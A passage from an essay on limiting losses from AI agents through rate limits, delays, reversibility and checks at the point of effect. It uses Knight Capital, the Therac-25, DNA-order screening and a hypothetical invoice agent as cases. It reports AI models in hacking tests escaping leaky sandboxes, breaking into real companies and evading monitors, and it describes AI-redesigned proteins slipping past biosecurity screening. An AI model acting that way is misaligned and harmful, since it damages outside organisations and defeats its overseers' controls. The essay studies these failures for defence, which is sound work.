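where U is the further loss that follows after the process has stopped, because nobody can undo what it did. If a payment service limits a shop's agent to $1,000 of refunds a day, and a weekly review is certain to catch bad refunds, the shop can lose at most $7,000 in refunds before someone stops the agent. If the agent also sent out a list of customers' addresses, any fraud that results belongs to U.

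The inequality is simple, but it holds whether the agent made a mistake, obeyed a stranger or worked against its owner. However, the limit must cover every route. A limit of $1,000 per account sets no overall bound if an attacker can keep opening accounts.

Four common measures each change part of the bound:

| Measure | Effect on the bound | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Lowers r | Blocks legitimate work on busy days |
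| Delay before an action takes effect | Subtracts the delay from T | Urgent actions have to wait |
| Reversible actions | Lowers U and may recover part of rT | Someone has to keep copies or hold money back |
| Confirmation through a second channel | Lowers r for large actions | Takes up people's time |

A rate limit has to allow for the busiest legitimate day. If the shop usually refunds $300 a day but needs to refund $3,000 after a faulty delivery, a limit of $1,000 will leave real customers waiting. A person can raise the limit for a day, but the agent must not be able to. Rate limits also don't help when a single action does all the damage, as when one call deleted PocketOS's database.

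A delay can help in that case. If every action waits for a time d, only the requests from the first T − d have taken effect by time T, and someone can cancel the rest. The first term falls to r(T − d), or to zero if someone notices within the delay. Railway's 48-hour wait gives a customer two days to discover that an agent has deleted a volume. The customer still has to find out in time, so the service should notify a person as well as the agent.

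Reversal works only if the agent cannot also destroy what is needed to undo its action, such as the separate copies from which Railway restored PocketOS's data. The service must also allow the reversal, and the gym's service did not.

A bank might confirm a large payment to a new recipient through a second channel by first phoning the customer on a number it already has. A thief who controls the customer's email can't answer that call. SWIFT's daily reports, drawn from its own records, apply the same idea after the payment. Banks have to reserve such calls for a few large payments, because customers who get them constantly will develop the approval fatigue that Anthropic found in Claude Code's users.

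### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million through orders that its systems were fully authorized to send. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the trouble began when a technician installed new code on only seven of the eight servers in Knight's order router.

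The router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, and the eighth server still contained that function. The function originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight had moved the counting elsewhere in 2005 without retesting the old function, so the eighth server sent orders indefinitely.

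The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had made about $3.15 billion of unintended sales. Trading venues filled the router's orders because they were valid and came from an approved broker. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the customers' orders as complete, but the router never received this information.

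A US rule meant to prevent such losses was already in force. The market access rule, adopted in 2010, had applied to Knight since July 2011. It requires brokers to have controls that block orders above pre-set credit or capital limits, and orders that look like errors or duplicates. These controls have to work whatever produced the order. Knight had several controls, but none could stop the router:

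| What Knight had | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Checks on orders before they reached the router | The router multiplied the orders afterwards |
| A cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It did not apply to these orders, which had arrived before the market opened |
| A $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained shares collected | Knight had not connected the limit to the sending of orders |
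| A screen showing the firm's positions | It gave no alerts, did not display the limits and lagged in heavy trading |
| 97 automatic emails about the fault before the market opened | Staff generally did not read such messages |

The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute. At that pace, the $2 million limit would have stopped the router in about a second if the limit had been able to block orders. A limit that tight might also have halted legitimate trading, since the account held shares from other sources. But even a firm-wide limit of $500 million would have taken effect in under four minutes. The loss would then have been about $35 million, if it had stayed in proportion to the positions.

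Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, which made T longer. Its staff searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, and those servers then began to fail in the same way as the eighth.

The rule did not prevent this because Knight had wrongly concluded that it complied. In its review, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data in the live market, but it fixed only that system. It later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. An AI company that audits its controls one by one could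 make the same mistake. A better test is to assume that the agent sends the worst orders it can, and check what would stop them.

### A radiation machine without its interlocks

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) found that the machine gave six people massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries. It could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target, so the beam was extremely dangerous if it came on at full strength with the target out of place.

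Models before the Therac-25 had hardware interlocks, which physically keep the beam off unless the parts are in position. The software in those models mainly made them more convenient to operate. Computing Cases' *System Safety* explains that the manufacturer removed many of the interlocks in the Therac-25 and made the software responsible for nearly all the safety checks. Yet the first safety analysis left the software out, according to *The Therac-25 Incidents*.

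The Therac-20, an earlier model, had one of the same software errors. Leveson and Turner report that the error was only a nuisance there because independent hardware shut the machine down. This is unusually good evidence for a check at the point of effect, since the same error injured patients on the later machine but not on the Therac-20.

The manufacturer's repairs included a circuit that measures the radiation and stops the beam after a single unsafe pulse. Leveson and Turner describe it as independent protection against many kinds of hardware and software fault. The circuit reduces T to the length of one pulse. The shorter T matters a great deal because doctors can't undo radiation injury, and U may include the patient's death.

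The protection lasts only as long as the circuit stays independent. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years later, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use. A spending limit that an agent can raise with its own credentials has the same defect. The limit may be in the right place, but the fault that makes the agent overspend could also make it raise the limit.

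### Screening orders for DNA

A design for a dangerous protein does no harm while it remains a computer file. To make the protein, someone needs DNA with the right sequence, and laboratories commonly order it from specialist suppliers. A supplier that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of known toxins and pathogens, and may also check who the customer is. This screening applies equally to a sequence from a textbook, a commercial AI model or a model running without safeguards on a private computer.

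Screening has to recognise the danger, however, and AI can make that harder. Most screening programs look for similarity to known sequences. Protein-design models can rewrite a protein so that its sequence looks different, yet the protein may still fold into nearly the same shape and work in the same way. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested, entirely on computers, whether such proteins would get past suppliers' screening tools in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025). heise online's *Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always recognised* reports that they created more than 75,000 variants of dangerous proteins and submitted them to four screening systems.

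The systems did not detect the variants reliably, and thousands went undetected. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports that variants evaded at least one system in every case before the repair. After the researchers and the tools' developers updated the software, it flagged 97% of the variants. The repair clearly helped, but subtracting one result from the other wouldn't give the size of the improvement, because the first counts cases in which any system failed and the second is a detection rate.

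The remaining 3% is not a good estimate of an attacker's chances. Later laboratory work with harmless proteins suggests that current design tools may not be able to make a protein that differs enough to evade the updated software and still functions. An attacker who orders many variants also risks exposure each time the supplier flags one. But design tools are improving, and a single success could be enough.

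A buyer might also split a sequence into short pieces. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, cut 5,505 sequences into pieces of 25 to 200 nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. Two of the four updated systems still worked well on pieces as short as 50 nucleotides. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous sequences and one raised too many false alarms, though newer versions of both did better. The test used only sequences that at least three of the four systems had already caught whole, so it measures how cutting affects the detection of recognisable sequences and provides little evidence about sequences that the systems had missed whole.

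Sequence similarity and danger usually go together, but the harm depends on what the protein does. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) therefore argues for screening that predicts function, starting with toxins, which it considers the easiest targets. Such screening would catch redesigned proteins more reliably. Wittmann and colleagues write that no such system is ready for use yet, and that a 50-nucleotide piece may not contain enough information to predict its function.

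### The screening rules in 2026

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy that makes the screening of DNA orders, previously voluntary, a condition of federal research money. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that laboratories with federal life-science funding will have to buy DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems, whereas the government previously relied mainly on suppliers' own assurances. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

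It also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in a customer's own laboratory and so bypass the suppliers. New machines will have to refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This puts the check in the device that makes the DNA, much like the circuit in the repaired Therac-25.

The policy does not cover private buyers. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to them, but neither had become law by mid-November. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that binding rules had been proposed in the European Union and New Zealand, and that the United Kingdom had voluntary guidance. Many countries have no rules.

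### Who pays, and who stays outside

Checks at the point of effect put the work on third parties. A booking company has to protect its customers from other people's agents, and a DNA supplier has to guard against misuse of designs it did not make. Zakaria and colleagues describe a free-rider problem, in which suppliers that skip screening can offer lower prices and faster delivery while everyone benefits from the screening that others do. They cite analyses for Britain and the EU in which the benefits of screening substantially exceed the costs. But those benefits go mainly to the public, so an individual supplier may still lose money by screening. This is a good reason for a rule that binds every supplier, as the market access rule binds every broker with direct access to US markets.

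A screening rule with gaps may do little to stop a buyer who can choose another supplier. Only 69 of more than 700 known DNA suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify, although others may screen without saying so. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030 and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want to keep buyers from finding out which suppliers would fill a dangerous order.

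That secrecy matters because a buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen can avoid being caught. As a rough calculation, suppose 80% of suppliers screen and 90% of those would catch a particular sequence. A buyer who picks one supplier at random would be caught 72% of the time, and a buyer who tries three would be caught at least once about 98% of the time. The new American policy makes this secrecy hard to keep because it creates a public list of certified suppliers so that laboratories know where to buy.

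Economic pressure could narrow the gap. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market, even without a treaty. Suppliers that sell only to customers elsewhere would not have this incentive. The new policy also does not cover benchtop machines that laboratories already own, a concern that 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The United States introduces new rules on synthetic DNA"), attributes to Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University. Gronvall adds that people can modify existing DNA without ordering a whole new sequence.

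### Orders that look harmless one at a time

A supplier may examine every order properly and still help someone assemble something dangerous if other suppliers provide the remaining pieces. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered fragments from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped fragments sufficient to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. Those 36 included 12 of the 13 tested suppliers that belonged to an industry group whose members promise to screen orders.

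Knight's router also sent orders that might each have looked acceptable, but a broker can add up its own orders, and the market access rule requires limits on the total. A DNA supplier can't add up a buyer's orders across suppliers because it doesn't have its competitors' records. Suppliers could pool their records, but customers have good reasons to object, because an order can reveal what a company is researching. PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a summary of the Senate bill, says that suppliers would have to support methods of detecting split orders that preserve privacy. Such methods are at an early stage. Until they work, nobody enforces a limit on what one buyer collects from several suppliers, because each supplier's check covers only its own shipments.

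### When the effect is a changed belief

The bound is least useful when an AI does harm by changing what people think. A payment passes through a bank and a DNA order through a supplier, but no outside party can step in between someone reading a false claim and believing it. An online platform can limit how many people an account reaches in an hour, which lowers r if we measure harm by the number of people misled. It can also remove the account, which ends T. Neither measure undoes what people already believe. In the British persuasion experiments, more than a third of the effect remained after a month.

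Sometimes a false belief leads to an action that an institution can check. If an AI persuades someone to send their savings to a thief, the bank can delay the payment and phone the customer, although a customer who still trusts the AI may confirm it. A hospital pharmacy can refuse a dangerous dose whatever convinced the doctor to prescribe it. But people also act on beliefs in ways that no institution reviews, such as ending a friendship or ignoring a symptom. Election officials can check that a person is eligible and votes only once, but the secret ballot rightly prevents them from checking how that person voted.

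## Finding and testing mismatches in one deployment

A company can look for mismatches before an agent starts work. In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer's agent reads invoices emailed by suppliers and pays the valid ones. On a normal day, it pays 400 invoices averaging $5,000 each, or about $2 million in total. The agent can read and send email, edit supplier records in the accounting system and call the bank's payment API. Its sandbox's allowlist contains only the mail server, the accounting system and the bank. A gate in the agent's framework refuses any payment above $50,000. Every two days, finance staff compare the bank statement with the company's purchase orders and supplier records.

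### From harms to routes

The team should list the harms before looking at the controls, which is the reverse of what Knight Capital did. For the invoice agent, the main harms are these:

- The company pays someone it owes nothing, or pays a supplier too much.
- A supplier does not get money it is owed.
- Confidential prices or bank details reach an outsider.
- Someone acts on a false message from the company, such as a supplier who ships goods to a thief's warehouse.

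Each harm needs its own list of routes. A wrong payment can happen in at least four ways. The agent can pay a thief's account after reading a planted instruction in an invoice. It can overpay a real supplier, for example by paying the same invoice twice. It can change the account number in a supplier's record, so a separate program that pays regular bills each night sends the money to the new account. Or it can email a clerk, who makes the payment with their own bank login.

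The table compares these routes with the existing checks. V (visibility) means the check can tell the wrong payment from a right one, C (coverage) means the route passes through the check, and T (timing) means the check acts before the money leaves. A missing letter means its condition fails.

| Route to a wrong payment | Network allowlist | $50,000 gate | Statement review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays a thief's account | C T | C T | V C |
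| The agent overpays a real supplier | C T | C T | V C |
| The agent edits a record and the nightly program pays | C T | none | C |
| The agent persuades a clerk to pay | C T | none | V C |

No cell has all three letters, so no check reliably prevents a wrong payment through any of the routes. The gate stops a single payment above $50,000, but a thief can ask for less. The review has no V in the third row because staff would compare the payment with the record that the agent changed. They could fix this by checking payments against a copy of the records that the agent cannot edit.

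### What the limits allow

At one call a second, the agent could make 3,600 payments of $50,000 in an hour, or $180 million. That is 90 days of normal spending. Because there is no daily ceiling, only the account balance limits the loss, and the agent could empty a $6 million account in two minutes.

A single ceiling on all payments would have to allow for the busiest day. If the company pays out $4 million at the end of some months, a thief could take $8 million before the two-day review. The company can set a much lower limit on accounts that nobody has confirmed. Suppose the bank allows $20,000 a day in total to unconfirmed accounts, and staff confirm an account by phoning the supplier on the number in its signed contract. If staff detect fraud within two days and stop the payments, the company can lose at most $40,000 to such accounts. This is the loss bound from the previous section,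 with *r* at $20,000 a day, *T* at two days and nothing lost afterwards.

The figure depends on several details:

- The ceiling must apply to any 24-hour period. If it resets at midnight, a fraud lasting 48 hours can fall on three calendar days and take $60,000.
- It must cover all unconfirmed accounts together, since a thief may have many.
- The bank must treat a changed account number as unconfirmed, and apply the ceiling to the nightly program and the clerks as well as the agent.
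- The agent must not be able to confirm an account or raise the ceiling. A clerk who asks for a payment should not be the person who confirms the account.

Under these conditions, the ceiling limits how much the company can lose to unconfirmed accounts through three of the four routes. It also delays some legitimate payments. If one invoice in 100 comes from a new supplier, the company receives about four such invoices a day, worth $20,000, so on busy days some suppliers will have to wait for a phone call. At ten minutes each, the calls take about 40 minutes of staff time a day.

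The ceiling does not limit overpayments to confirmed suppliers, so these could still empty the account. The bank or a separate payment program could refuse any payment that exceeds the total of the company's unpaid orders with that supplier. An agent could then still pay for goods that never arrived. An honest supplier would probably return the money, but might be unable to if it went bankrupt.

Payment limits also don't prevent the other harms on the list, and they make late payment more likely. The company could let the agent email only addresses in its supplier records, but the agent could still send one supplier's prices to a competing supplier or give a supplier a false delivery address. A person could approve changes to delivery addresses, since these are rare, but checking for confidential prices would mean reading every email.

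Someone has to keep track of the gaps that remain. In *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026) propose a lasting record of each gap between what an agent's task requires and what its access allows. CVE numbers identify published software flaws, and these gaps have none. The record lists an owner, the evidence and a review date, and it stays open until the owner has retested every affected system or someone has formally accepted the risk.

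Their example comes from a company where three developers had turned off approval prompts for their programming agents. Two of the agents deleted tables from live databases. The company did not treat the deletions as security incidents because the tables were temporary and the developers wanted them gone. But nothing would have stopped the agents from deleting an important table. Salomon and his co-authors work for a security company and have not released the underlying records, so the case illustrates the problem without showing how common it is. In the invoice deployment, a record for overpayments would remain open even if months passed without an overpayment.

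### A boundary that was open

The table describes how the checks should behave, but a deployed check may behave differently. In Anthropic's 2026 hacking tests, for example, models that were supposed to be offline had internet access. Of the 141,006 runs the company reviewed in July, six had led to break-ins at real organisations, including the run that published a malicious package.

Four of the other five runs used Claude Opus 4.7 and attacked the same real company, whose name closely resembled the fictional target's. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target before it found the real company's website. It then downloaded users' email addresses, read chat histories and deleted a user account. The model acknowledged in its written reasoning that the site was real, but treated it as part of the exercise because the site was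 reachable from the exercise network and the names matched.

The open connection made the attack possible, and the model also took it as a sign of permission. When Anthropic replayed the run, the model acted against the site about 69% of the time. This fell to 23% when the site's output included a notice barring access, and to zero with an explicit prohibition from the operator.

The remaining run used an unreleased research model. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model searched for the machine on the internet. It tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica, scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name. Stopping there may have been luck, since the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from that point.

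This model had reached the internet through the machines it was supposed to attack, so a connection test on only the model's machine could have missed this. The test must also cover every machine the agent might take over, and it must continue during the run because conditions can change, as they did when the target shut down.

Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which is to investigate all four independently. The incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally cut off its target by giving it an address that conflicted with another machine's. It tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because of a configuration error, and seven later attempts also failed. The model eventually broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information.

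The July review had missed this run because the AI agent Anthropic used to search for relevant transcripts left some out. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first filter flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The January run had still taken about seven months to detect. In July, Anthropic wrote that neither of the two affected organisations it had reached by then had noticed the intrusion.

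Google had a similar problem with the same testing partner. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* reports that in May, Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real organisations, once by guessing a password and twice by using credentials it found publicly available. Google said the model stopped each time, but it had already gained access.

### Testing while the system runs

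According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused its hacking tests and added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation.

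Outside partners now have to check before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed. They should also let the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and confirm that the task can be solved. Prompts must state what is in scope and give limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". An instruction still applies if the network is open, whereas the earlier statement that the model had no internet access became false.

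However, an instruction can lose its effect as an agent works. When Anthropic replayed the run that published the package, a reminder of the permitted scope made the model stop 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. The network block therefore has to work even when the agent ignores the prompt.

Monitors need testing on more than one kind of failure. Anthropic replayed the incidents through the automatic judge from Claude Code, which would have blocked 66% of the actions in the package run and 55% of those by Opus 4.7. It would have blocked only 7% of the research model's actions, possibly because they resembled an ordinary hacking exercise, which the judge's instructions allowed.

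The manufacturer can run similar tests on its invoice agent. Every hour, a test program on the agent's machine could try to contact an address that the allowlist should block. Every night, it could ask the bank to send $20,001 to an unconfirmed account that the company secretly owns. The bank should refuse, but if it doesn't, the company still has the money. The nightly test would reveal, for example, that someone raised the ceiling for a busy week and forgot to lower it. Both tests should use the agent's own credentials, because an employee's login might have different limits. If any test request gets through, a program outside the agent's control should suspend payments until a person has found the cause.

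### Measuring harm where it lands

Those tests check the limits, but the company also needs to know how often the agent makes a wrong payment. It could plant false invoices in a copy of the system and read the agent's replies, but a reply can sound safe while money moves. The benchmark *SafeClawBench* therefore keeps three separate counts for its 600 attack tasks:

- Unsafe text: a second model judges whether the agent's answer goes along with the attack.
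- Audit evidence: reviewers' programs examine only the unsafe answers for something more concrete, such as a disclosed secret or a commitment to a harmful action.
- Sandbox harm: the agent gets working tools, and fixed rules check whether it harmfully changed files, email, databases or other stored data.

With no added protection in the prompt, five models gave these results:

| Model | Unsafe text | Audit evidence | Sandbox harm |
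|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.0% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.8% | 6.7% | 2.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.5% | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 35.5% | 22.2% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44.2% | 29.8% | 11.3% |

A company choosing between GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.6-Plus by the safety of their text answers would pick GLM-5.1, which caused three times as much harm in the sandbox. Across the five models, adding a short protective reminder before and after the user's message cut unsafe answers from 840 to 445 out of 3,000, and cases of sandbox harm from 124 to 76. A longer set of rules cut unsafe answers further, to 272, but cases of sandbox harm stayed at 76.

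In the benchmark, 291 of 347 cases of sandbox harm (84%) occurred on tasks where the text had passed. About 85% of all text answers passed, so one would expect a similar share even if the text result were unrelated to harm. Sandbox harm occurred on 2.9% of tasks where the text had passed and 3.1% of tasks where it had failed, so in these tests the text result was almost useless for predicting harm on the same task. Part of the reason may be that the text and the sandbox harm came from separate runs.

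These results come from invented attacks on models that have since been replaced, so they don't estimate how often an invoice agent would fail. The manufacturer can use the same method to test its own system, recording how often the agent accepts a false invoice in its text, how often its log shows an attempt to pay, and how much money leaves a simulated bank account. It has to measure the money after the nightly program has run, or it will miss every payment caused by an edited record. The test also needs clerks who receive the agent's emails without knowing which invoices are false.

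If the company plants 100 false invoices and none leads to a wrong payment, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. An attacker with a new method could also succeed more often than the test invoices did. The company therefore still needs the ceiling at the bank.

### Raftari's assurance cycle

Abbas Raftari of Walsh College in Michigan proposes a more formal version of this process in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*. It has five stages, and each must produce the evidence that permits the next one to begin. For the invoice agent, they might look like this:

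| Stage | Work on the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Anticipate | List the harms, the routes and the likely configuration errors |
| Constrain | Set the bank's ceilings and limit the agent's credentials |
| Verify | Try to break every limit before launch |
| Observe and intervene | Repeat the tests during operation and suspend payments if one fails |
| Learn and reauthorize | After a wrong payment, restart only when a test shows that the cause is gone |

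The last stage is the most useful addition. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to do more than block the escape routes it knew about before restarting its hacking tests in July. It would also have had to explain why agents kept looking for a way out, and then test the repaired system against an agent trying to escape.

Raftari's mathematics is less convincing. An action may run only if it is in scope, uses an approved resource, has a risk score below a threshold and has valid authorization. An overpayment to a confirmed supplier could meet every condition except the risk threshold, and the paper doesn't explain how to calculate a score that would detect it.

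The paper also suggests combining the strength of six kinds of protection, such as network limits and monitoring, by multiplying their scores when their failures are independent. If each works 90% of the time, the result is 53%, the chance that all six work at once. That is the right calculation if a failure in any one of them lets the harm through. If any one of them could stop the harm alone, the chance of all six failing would be one in a million. The table of routes and checks shows which calculation applies to each route. For instance, the network allowlist does not help stop a payment to a thief's account at an approved bank.

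Nobody has yet tested the framework as a whole. Raftari calls it conceptual, says that the risk model is not calibrated, and proposes seven hypotheses to test. One is that agents will probe boundaries less when a task is impossible if they have a safe way to give up. Anthropic has some evidence for this. When it replayed the research model's run with a working command for ending the task and a promise of no penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone. But this was one model in one situation, and the result is little help in judging whether the complete cycle works better than a few well-chosen limits.

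The proposed experiments would add the protections one at a time to simulated company networks. Some networks would be sealed but have hidden weaknesses, and others would have a connection that the agent had been told did not exist. The experiments would also measure false alarms, staff workload and cost. Raftari accepts that it would count against the more complex design if conventional controls did equally well for less money. For the manufacturer, the bank's ceiling and 40 minutes of phone calls a day already limit losses from payments to unconfirmed accounts to $40,000, so any further control on those payments would have to be cheap.
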